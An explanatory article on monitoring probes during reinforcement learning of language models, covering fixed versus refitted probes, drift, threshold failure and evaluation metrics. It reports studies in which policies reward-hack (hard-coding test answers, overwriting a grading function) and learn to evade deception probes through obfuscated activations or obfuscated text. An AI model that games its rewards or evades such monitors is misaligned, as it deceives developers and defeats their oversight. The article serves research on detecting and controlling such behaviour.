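# Fixed versus periodically refitted monitoring probes during reinforcement learning

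## What a monitoring probe does during reinforcement learning

A monitoring probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for a property such as deception, harmful content or reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend). Developers can run a probe on a deployed model or while reinforcement learning is still changing the model. During reinforcement learning, they must decide whether to fit the probe once or refit it as training proceeds.

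### Activations and the linear probe

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read its values, or activations, at a given layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, each token's vector has 8,192 entries.

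Many abstract properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space of vectors, and a very simple classifier can then pick them out. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the intermediate layers of a network represent. A linear probe takes the activation h of one token and computes

z(h) = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is high when h points in the direction of w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z to a value between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, such a probe has 8,193 numbers to fit, compared with about 70 billion in the model. Some probes place a small neural network before the weighted sum, so their boundary can be curved instead of flat.

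To fit a probe, developers collect text labelled as having or lacking the property, run it through the model, store the activations at a chosen layer, and adjust w and b until the scores agree with the labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. It also gives every token the label of the whole completion, so a harmless phrase inside a harmful answer is labelled harmful.

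Fitting a probe takes little compute, but labelling the data may be expensive. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts for part of their data. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect false factual claims and had a second language model check each claim with a web search.

### From token scores to a decision

In reinforcement learning, the unit of interest is the rollout, which is one complete output or trajectory of actions sampled from the model during training. A rollout may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own probe score, and pooling reduces these scores to one number.

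The simplest rule, last-token pooling, keeps only the last token's score. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens, and max pooling takes the highest. Attention pooling learns the weighting from data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained query vector rates every token, a softmax turns the ratings into weights that sum to one, and a linear classifier scores the weighted average. A developer can also pool in stages, as in *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026), which scores each step of a model's written reasoning and then averages the step scores.

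The pooling rule can matter as much as the probe's weights. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes on very long prompts that contained a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code. With mean pooling, the probe missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. A linear probe trained the same way, but pooled by the maximum of a moving average, missed under 2%. However, it also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for mean pooling.

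A probe fires when the pooled score exceeds a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of the fitting, and the right value depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A score of 0.5 is a meaningful reference point only if the probe is well calibrated, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of the property. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found their probes imperfectly calibrated and therefore avoided using 0.5 as a reference point.

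Papers on these probes often report two measures of quality. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on a threshold. To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags, say, 1% of negative examples, then calculates the share of positive examples it flags.

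A probe can have a high AUROC but low recall at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 and a recall of 43% at a 1% false-positive rate. When deception is rare, most of the rollouts a probe flags can be honest. If one rollout in a thousand is deceptive, a probe with 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 43 of the 100 deceptive rollouts among 100,000, along with 999 honest ones.

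The threshold can also fail while the ranking stays perfect. For example, a probe might score honest rollouts between −4 and −2 and deceptive ones between 2 and 4, with the threshold at 0. If every score rises by 5, the deceptive rollouts still rank above the honest ones and AUROC remains 1.0, but the probe now flags every rollout. A drop of 5 would make it flag none. This is a practical concern for a probe that runs throughout training, because the model producing the activations keeps changing.

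### Reinforcement learning of a language model

The model in training is the policy. At each step it receives a prompt and produces several rollouts. A checking program or a separate reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective as

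average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, take rollouts from the policy and average the difference between the log-probability the policy assigns to each and the log-probability the reference assigns to it. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts towards text that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. The penalty compares probabilities of text, and so places no direct limit on how far the activations may move.

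Most of the experiments use one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional model to predict the reward to come at each token, and reinforces a token according to how far the outcome exceeds that prediction, a difference called the advantage. PPO also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved outside a set range in the desired direction.

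Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the additional model. It compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another, and the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In GRPO, a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 receives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, while Parekh and Goyal use eight. PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, which may discourage long responses, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out. GRPO adds it directly to the loss.

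### Four uses of a probe score

A developer can use each rollout's probe score in several ways. These uses differ in how much pressure they put on the probe, meaning how strongly training favours whatever lowers the score.

**Watching only.** The score goes into a log or an alert and is not used in the update. Kramár and colleagues describe this kind of use outside training, where their work informed the probes that monitor user requests to Google's Gemini models for cyber-attacks. In reinforcement learning, a probe used this way puts no direct pressure on the model, but it may add some indirectly if developers choose between training runs by their probe scores.

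**Discarding flagged rollouts.** Parekh and Goyal use a probe that detects reasoning steps written after the model could already have given the correct answer. When a rollout's average probe score reaches the threshold, they set both its reward and its advantage to zero. The policy learns nothing directly from that rollout, but the zeroed reward changes the advantages of the others in the group. In the example above, if the probe flags one of the two correct rollouts, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantage of the remaining correct rollout rises from 1 to about 1.7. Training now favours correct answers that score below the threshold, but how far below makes no difference.

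**Subtracting a penalty from the reward.** The reward becomes r − λs, where s is the probe score and λ a chosen weight. Every difference in score then affects the reward, including differences between rollouts that a threshold would treat alike. Under GRPO, even a very small penalty can determine the whole update for a group. If all rollouts in the group solve the task equally well, r cancels out when their rewards are compared, leaving only the differences in probe score. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ too. Prasad and colleagues go further and make the probe score a factor in the reward, multiplying it by a language model's ratings of legibility and substance.

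**Differentiating through the probe.** In the uses above, the score affects the policy's update only as a number attached to a finished rollout. Here the developer makes the score part of the loss and computes its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For a linear probe, the gradient of z(h) with respect to h is w, so the probe's weights determine which way the optimiser moves the activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a loss of max(0, 1 + z(h)) averaged over tokens, plus a KL term on harmless text. The model samples its own completions, as in reinforcement learning, but there is no reward, and the update comes from gradients through the probe. This difference from reinforcement learning matters because the paper also contains the most detailed comparison of fixed and refitted probes so far.

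The four are ordered by expected pressure, not by measured harm. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay on an AI safety forum, describes a reward without gradients through the probe as less concerning, but says it is unknown how much harder this makes the probe to break. One commenter there suspects the reverse, because gradients through one probe may defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the model something that defeats many.

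### Why the choice arises, and the three arrangements

Developers fit a probe to the activations of one model, normally the policy's starting point. Reinforcement learning then changes both the text the policy writes and the parameters that turn text into activations, and either change can move the probe's scores. If the score influences training, the policy may also learn to evade the probe, so that its score falls while the behaviour persists. Reward models pose a similar problem. An old reward model might no longer suffice for the current policy, so *DeepSeekMath* explored continuing to train its reward model on fresh rollouts mixed with 10% of older data. The same reasoning supports refitting a probe, but refitting requires labels that are still correct, interrupts the run, and makes scores harder to compare over time. A further concern, raised in the essay, is that refitting a probe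 every hundred steps or so might push the model towards representations that no probe can easily read.

Developers have answered with three arrangements. In all of them the current policy writes the rollouts.

| Arrangement | Whose activations the probe reads | The probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe reading the policy | The current policy's | Fitted once, before training |
| Fixed probe reading a frozen copy | Those of an unchanging copy of the starting model | Fitted once, before training |
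| Refitted probe reading the policy | The current policy's | Fitted again during training |

The frozen copy receives the policy's finished rollout as input, token by token, and generates no text itself. The probe reads the activations that the rollout produces in the copy. Parekh and Goyal use this setup, as do Prasad and colleagues when they compute rewards in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed and refitted probes that both read the policy itself. Across these papers, "frozen" can describe either a probe or a model whose weights stay fixed, so a frozen probe may be reading a policy that changes at every step.

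## How training the policy changes what a probe reads

Both the policy's new text and its changed parameters can change a fixed probe's scores, and an average score does not separate the two causes. Comparing the probe's scores on the starting model and the current policy, with both run over the same rollouts, does separate them.

### Text shift and weight shift

Let h₀(x) be the activation that the starting model produces on a text x, and hₜ(x) the activation that the policy produces on the same text after t updates. Let x₀ be rollouts from the starting model and xₜ rollouts from the policy at step t. If each expression below stands for an average over rollouts, the score was z(h₀(x₀)) at the start and is now z(hₜ(xₜ)). Adding and subtracting z(h₀(xₜ)), the starting model's score on the new text, gives

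z(hₜ(xₜ)) − z(h₀(x₀)) = [z(h₀(xₜ)) − z(h₀(x₀))] + [z(hₜ(xₜ)) − z(h₀(xₜ))]

The first bracket is the text shift, in which one model reads new text and old text. The second is the weight shift, in which two models read the same new text. For a linear probe with mean or last-token pooling, b cancels and each bracket equals w multiplied by a difference between average activations:

text shift = w · (h₀(xₜ) − h₀(x₀))

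weight shift = w · (hₜ(xₜ) − h₀(xₜ))

Ordinary logging supplies every term except z(h₀(xₜ)). To get it, the developer keeps the starting checkpoint, runs it on the policy's finished rollouts, and applies the probe at the same layer with the same pooling rule. Suppose the average logged score was −2.0 at the start of training and is −1.9 now, but the new rollouts average +0.5 when the probe is applied to the starting model. The text shift is then +2.5 and the weight shift is −2.4. The policy is writing text that the original model and probe would have flagged far more often, but the log looks stable because the weight changes have cancelled almost all of the increase in the score.

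The weight shift can be measured for each rollout, because both models process the same tokens. The text shift can only be measured as an average, because no old rollout corresponds to a given new one. The split also depends on which text the developer uses to measure the weight shift. Using the old text instead of the new may give a different result, because an update can change activations more on some texts than on others. For a probe applied to a frozen copy of the model, only the text shift remains.

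### What new text does to the scores

Reinforcement learning can greatly change the text a policy writes. Much of this training now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a reward does not constrain the written reasoning, which can drift away from ordinary language and occasionally becomes illegible. Format and length change too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9% to 53%. In one long run, completions on the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. A probe that averages over tokens would then be averaging over very different text.

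A change in the text can make a probe less accurate even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted probes on medical questions in textbook style and tested them on three other registers, where AUROC fell by an average of 0.095. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested a deception probe under eight styles, such as sarcasm and pirate speech. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe performed at chance in every style. A 1-billion-parameter model followed the style instructions less well, and its probe kept a mean AUROC of 0.652. The paper attributes the probe's failures to fitting it on neutral-style text, which let it rely on surface differences that the style instructions then overwrote. Reinforcement learning rarely changes style so abruptly, but a probe with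 this weakness would also be vulnerable to slower changes.

A text shift can reflect a real change in the policy's behaviour rather than an error in the probe. If the policy starts to hack its reward more often, a good probe's average score should rise. Suppose harmful rollouts score 2 on average and benign ones −2. If the share of harmful rollouts grows from 1% to 79%, the overall average rises from −1.96 to 1.16, even though the scores within each class have not changed. Developers therefore need some labelled rollouts so that they can compute both shifts separately for positive and negative examples.

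The share of a probe's flags that are correct also depends on how common the behaviour is, which training can change. Suppose a probe has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 rollouts with 1% positives, it flags 90 of the 100 positives and 198 of the 9,900 negatives, so about 31% of its flags are correct. With 79% positives, it flags 7,110 positives and 42 negatives, so about 99% are correct. When a penalty makes the behaviour rare, most of the remaining flags are false alarms, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the probe has deteriorated.

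When few cases are positive, accuracy is an especially poor measure of how well a probe works. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) fitted a probe to detect whether a video-language model had seen enough of a video to answer a question, then applied it to new videos with the model frozen. On one set, where 27% of cases were positive, the original threshold gave 57.6% accuracy. Recalibrating on eight labelled videos raised this to 72.8%, but always answering "not ready" would have given 72.7%. The probe's AUROC on the sets with few positives was between 0.65 and 0.76, so it still separated positives from negatives better than chance, which the accuracy figures didn't show.

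The same label can also come to cover new behaviour. A developer might fit a reward-hacking probe on programs that hard-code the expected test outputs. If the policy later learns to edit the test file, a human would give both behaviours the same label, but the probe was fitted on examples of only one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this problem. If every fitting example asks for the true answer, then "true" and "the answer the prompt asks for" have identical labels, and fitting yields one probe for both. When the prompt asks for a false answer, the two labels become opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the requested answer must add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 for the requested answer would score 0.02 for truth, even if the model's weights had never changed.

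### How far activations move on the same text

Du and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of activation drift during reinforcement learning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. They trained one autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from the starting model and all checkpoints, then held it fixed, because separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, which makes checkpoints hard to compare.

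Their main run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, so every checkpoint received identical text and the measured change came only from the weights. The overlap between active features, calculated as the number active in both models divided by the number active in either, fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. About 86% of the total rise in amplified features came in the first 50 steps.

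The change was larger near the output. For each layer the authors found the feature whose average activation had changed most:

| Layer (of 28) | Largest change in a feature's average activation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.013 |
| 13 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.017 |
| 24 | 0.032 |
| 27 | 0.060 |

The features that grew the most were those that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and other formatting. This suggests that changes in the model's weights would affect a fixed probe less at an early or middle layer than near the output, provided the probe can read the property there. Developers usually choose the layer with the best validation score on the starting model. On this evidence, they should also consider how stable the layer is.

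The study is a limited guide to probes. The dictionary left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could miss drift there. The rise with depth is more informative than the absolute sizes, because each layer had its own dictionary and the appendix lists changes of up to 0.81 for single features in a comparison of training runs. The measurements also come from prompts, whereas a probe in reinforcement learning usually scores text the policy generates.

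Other kinds of training do not show the same pattern across layers. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The probes deteriorated at most of the six layers tested. When the original weights were also compressed to four bits, probes at the middle layers deteriorated most. In a subset of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts. An early layer is therefore a reasonable candidate for a fixed probe, but a developer would still have to measure its weight shift on an intermediate checkpoint.

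### From moving activations to moving scores

Large changes in the activations need not produce large changes in the score. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) gives an upper limit for a small network that reads a model's activations and adjusts the reward:

|Φ(hₜ) − Φ(h₀)| ≤ L · ‖hₜ − h₀‖

Here Φ is the network's output, ‖hₜ − h₀‖ is the distance the activation has moved, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in output per unit of movement. For a linear probe, L is the length of w. The limit is zero if the activations come from a frozen model given the same text.

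Over 1,000 training steps, Chu also found that the variance of the scoring network's output was 0.002 when the activations came from a frozen model and 0.087 when they came from the changing policy. Because the scoring network was also fixed, the variation in the frozen case can come only from the text. For this scorer, changes in the policy's weights appear to have mattered much more than changes in the text. The result comes from a single-author preprint and concerns a reward component, not a monitoring probe.

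The bound is loose because it assumes the worst direction of movement. If the activation moves by a vector d, the exact change in a linear probe's score is

w · d = ‖w‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the probe's weights. The bound sets cos θ to 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and cos θ is close to zero.

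Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the angle θ between the shift in average activation and the probe direction in Mistral-7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. For random directions, |cos θ| averaged 0.012. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the average activation of benign prompts had moved 29 units, with each entry scaled by its standard deviation. The cosine between this shift and the probe direction was −0.0013, so the average score changed by about a thousandth of the maximum possible for a shift of that size. Fine-tuning on a safety dataset moved the average by 51 units with a cosine of 0.041. The score change was only about 4% of the maximum, but the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged rose by 27 percentage points.

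The total distance moved is therefore a poor warning sign, and so is general similarity between the two models' activations. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer, while the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled. Developers learn more from the movement along w, which is the weight shift in the score.

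These figures come from training that did not involve the probe. When a developer differentiates through a linear probe, the gradient points along w, so cos θ may end up much further from zero.

### When the threshold fails and when the ranking fails

Shifting all of a probe's scores by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can greatly reduce recall at a fixed threshold. Suppose harmful rollouts have normally distributed scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, benign rollouts have mean −2 and the same spread, and the threshold is 0. AUROC is 0.998, recall is 97.7% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. If every score falls by 3, the harmful mean becomes −1 and the benign mean −5. The distance between the classes is the same, so AUROC remains 0.998, but recall drops to 15.9%. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the original recall and false-positive rate.

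If only the harmful scores fall by 3, recall at the old threshold is again 15.9%, but the harmful mean is now −1, the benign mean is −2, and AUROC is 0.76. No threshold can recover the lost performance, because many harmful rollouts now score below benign ones. The two failures have the same recall, but AUROC on labelled rollouts distinguishes them.

Shire and Kim found the first kind of failure in publicly released models. They fitted a linear probe for harmful prompts on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. They gave both versions the same underlying prompts. From the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The table gives this case and six others. Its second column averages the ratio of the two false-positive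 rates over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the average rates.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base → instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
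| OLMo-2-7B, supervised → preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference training → final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, supervised → preference training | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference training → final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The final step for both OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it barely changed how the threshold behaved. This is the most relevant comparison in the table, and it is reassuring for a probe used only for monitoring. However, each pair had its own newly fitted probe, so the rows do not show how small shifts would accumulate for a probe fitted at the beginning. The probes were also tested on prompts rather than rollouts, and no reward depended on them. The large OLMo-2 shift may partly reflect a change in input format, since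 the base model received plain text and its successor received text in a chat template.

A uniform shift, as in the worked example, explains only some of these failures. Shire and Kim rescaled the benign scores from before each update to match the mean and standard deviation of the scores after it. This predicted the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 77% of the 22 later test cases where the rate had clearly changed. Matching only the mean did so in 41%. Developers who log the average benign score should therefore log the standard deviation too.

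Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases they tested, the false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. The reset needs no new labels, but it does not guarantee that recall will return to its old level. For the Mistral-7B update in the first row, recall was 35.1% after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

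*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less complete recovery after supervised fine-tuning that removed models' refusals. Across 72 test cases from six models, a frozen probe for harmful prompts kept an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. But its old threshold gave an accuracy of at most 0.60 in 49 of those cases, and accuracy was lowest where the scores had moved furthest. Resetting the threshold using only benign prompts, which was tried on four of the models, gave accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97. This restored high accuracy for some probes but left others below the 0.67 that flagging every prompt would have scored on the test set of 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

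Changes in the text a policy writes make it harder to reset a probe's threshold correctly during reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous paper in which resetting the threshold on benign inputs restored the false-positive rate only if those inputs came from the population used to validate it. Rollouts stored at the start of training may no longer resemble what the policy writes, so a developer would need fresh rollouts, and someone would have to confirm that they are benign.

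A probe's ranking of examples can also fail. Duan tested probes for four properties on two models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median AUROC fell by 0.037. It fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Shire and Kim applied the same criteria to their 18 main cases and found no failures. Differences in the probes may explain this, though neither paper tested this explanation. Duan read a single token at six preset layers and used at most 1,000 examples per property, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens, fitted on 3,200 prompts and chose the layer with the best AUROC. The property also matters. Across all of Duan's updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes of private information but in only 8% for probes of refusal.

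*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites evidence from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that a probe's ranking can also fail after reinforcement learning itself, even though their training with verifiable rewards never optimised against the probe. On text from outside the probe's original domain, mean AUROC across four models fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. The models differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261, and the drop may reflect the change of text as well as the change in weights.

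A probe can stop ranking examples correctly even when the activations still contain the information. In 42 of Duan's cases, a new probe fitted to the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The property was usually still linearly readable, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

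## Keeping the probe fixed and reading the policy in training

In the simplest arrangement, a developer fits a probe on the starting model's activations and applies it, unchanged, to the policy's activations throughout training. How well this works depends largely on how the developer uses the probe's score.

### The case for a fixed probe

With w and b constant, any change in the average score comes from a text shift or a weight shift. A refit adds a third cause, so if the average score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 across a refit, the fall may reflect only the new w and b. With a fixed probe, a developer can plot one curve for the whole run and compare any two checkpoints on it, after allowing for the weight shift.

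If the score is part of the reward, a refit also changes the training target. The same text might score 0.8 before the refit and 0.5 after it. Under PPO, the value model, which predicts future reward, would have learned the old scores and would need time to adjust. A fixed probe avoids these jumps, although its score for a given text can still drift as the policy's activations change.

A fixed probe also needs labels only once and takes little engineering. In a reward-hacking benchmark described below, the researchers added one GPU to the original four to collect activations. A run then took about 3.5 hours instead of 3 and cost about $60.

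The initial choice of probe matters more when the probe is fixed, because nobody corrects it later. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used probe scores to train a model that generates tasks, found that accuracy and calibration were not enough to identify a useful reward. A probe may classify held-out examples well but give almost the same score to everything the current policy writes, so the rewards differ too little for reinforcement learning to learn from. The paper therefore also measured the variance of the reward on a fixed sample of the policy's outputs before training. That probe read a frozen reference model, but the same check would work for one that reads the policy.

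### The term that policy gradients leave out

Let x be a rollout and θ the policy's parameters. With a probe penalty, the reward is

R(x, θ) = r(x) − λ · s(h_θ(x))

The task reward r depends only on the text. The probe score s also depends on θ, because the same text produces different activations once the parameters change. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of each one's probability times its reward:

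J(θ) = Σ π_θ(x) · R(x, θ)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π_θ equals π_θ · ∇log π_θ, both terms can be written as averages over sampled rollouts, denoted E:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, θ) · ∇log π_θ(x) ] − λ · E[ ∇s(h_θ(x)) ]

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives this two-term form for any performance measure that depends on the parameters. The first term changes how often the policy produces each rollout, and the second changes the score of a rollout whose text stays the same. For a linear probe, the second term pushes the activations opposite to w, which can lower the score without any change in behaviour.

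Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO compute only the first term. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they treat the return as a sampled number that weights the update, and the gradient runs through the policy's log-probabilities but not through the reward function. Omitting the second term makes no difference when the reward comes from a test suite or a human rater, because the term is then zero. When a probe reads the policy, the term is generally not zero, so the gradient is incomplete. This helps the developer, because it removes the most direct pressure towards evasion.

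The omission also means the score need not be differentiable, so a flag that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold can serve as a reward. By contrast, the pathwise derivative, which propagates a derivative through a sample path (*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, 2015), requires a continuous function.

All rollouts in a batch come from the same parameters, so if the policy wrote the same text twice, the probe would give both copies the same score. Comparing rollouts can therefore favour one text over another, but not one internal encoding of a text over another encoding of the same text. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows theoretically that a probe penalty under policy-gradient training gives the policy an incentive to change its text but not to disguise its activations.

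The activations still change, because any update that makes some text more likely changes parameters that other computations also use. These side effects can raise or lower the probe's score on a given text.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead differentiates through the probe, so the probe loss supplies only the second term. The models in that study quickly evaded frozen probes, but because of this difference, the result is weak evidence about how a fixed probe would fare when its score is only a number in the reward.

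### How selection can still favour low scores

The task reward can still reinforce behaviour that the probe misses. Suppose four rollouts all pass the tests and earn a task reward of 1, and the developer subtracts the probe score, weighted by λ = 1.

| Rollout | Probe score | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.93 |
| Honest, false alarm | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.42 |
| Hard-coded answer, caught | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.44 |
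| Hard-coded answer, missed | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.93 |

Training reinforces the missed hack exactly as much as the honest solution, and it makes the honest rollout with a false alarm less likely. If missed hacks share some feature of wording or structure, repeated updates will make that feature more common. The probe's average score then falls while the hacking continues, even though the policy's encoding of any given text has not changed.

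How much the policy learns to evade a fixed probe depends on the other ways it can earn reward. If honest rollouts can score well on both the task and the probe, the reward doesn't particularly favor hacks that the probe misses. Models learned to evade a fixed probe in experiments that directly rewarded them for it, although some probe designs resisted evasion.

### Deception probes in a coding task

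Taufeeque and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the policy was not rewarded for harmful output. The policy wrote a Python function and could see the test case used to score it, so it could either solve the problem or hard-code the expected answer. A length penalty made hard-coding the highest-reward strategy. They then subtracted a penalty based on a deception probe from the reward and examined what kind of policy resulted in four models.

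Training can produce an honest policy or one of two kinds of obfuscation. With *obfuscated activations*, the policy writes deceptive text, but its internal representations no longer trigger the probe. With an *obfuscated policy*, the deceptive text itself gets past the probe. The first corresponds to the weight shift and the second to the text shift, so running the finished text through the original model distinguishes them.

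By the end of training, obfuscated policies often had lower probe scores than honest ones. A developer who picked the training run with the lowest average score could therefore choose a deceptive policy over an honest one.

The sizes of the probe penalty and the KL penalty both affected the outcome. A larger probe penalty further reduces the reward for detected deception. A larger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which rarely produces hard-coded answers or the unusual text that obfuscated policies write. With both penalties high enough, training produced honest policies in all four models. These policies passed all the tests about as often as policies trained with no incentive to hack, so the penalties did not noticeably reduce coding ability.

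This is the strongest evidence for using a probe in the reward, but a developer may struggle to tell when the penalties are high enough. In this task, a researcher can check whether a function hard-codes its answer. Without such a check, a low probe score could come from an honest policy or an obfuscated one. The KL penalty helps only if the starting model rarely shows the unwanted behaviour.

Activations drifted away from the detector with or without a probe penalty, which is the most important result for a probe used only for monitoring. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the AUROC of general deception probes on the hard-coding task fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The probe penalty did not increase the drift.

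A new probe fitted on labelled examples from the coding task reached an AUROC of 1.00, so hard-coding was still easy to detect from the activations. But some of the general probes that failed had been fitted after the reinforcement learning. Refitting on the old kind of deception data was therefore not enough, and the developer needed examples of the new behaviour.

The drop may have occurred because the probe stopped tracking deception, or because the trained models no longer represented hard-coding as deceptive. The share of responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% after it, which supports the second explanation. A deception probe could then work correctly and still miss the hard-coding that the developer wants to detect. A probe fitted directly on hard-coding avoids this problem, because its label does not depend on whether the model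 represents hard-coding as deceptive.

The researchers also tried retraining the probe on the current policy's activations during reinforcement learning, but this had little effect on how often training ended in an honest or an obfuscated policy. One explanation is that refitting mainly corrects for shifts in the activations, whereas the penalty acts on the text. The result appears only in an appendix, but it comes from reinforcement learning rather than from training with gradients through the probe.

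### A fixed probe against reward hacking

A December 2025 benchmark compared several monitors on a task where the policy learns to hack without being prompted to. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 LeetCode programming problems. The environment evaluated each solution by calling a function named in the prompt, but a loophole let the policy overwrite that function with its own. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in only 0.09% of cases. In every run without intervention, the policy found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in 79% of test cases.

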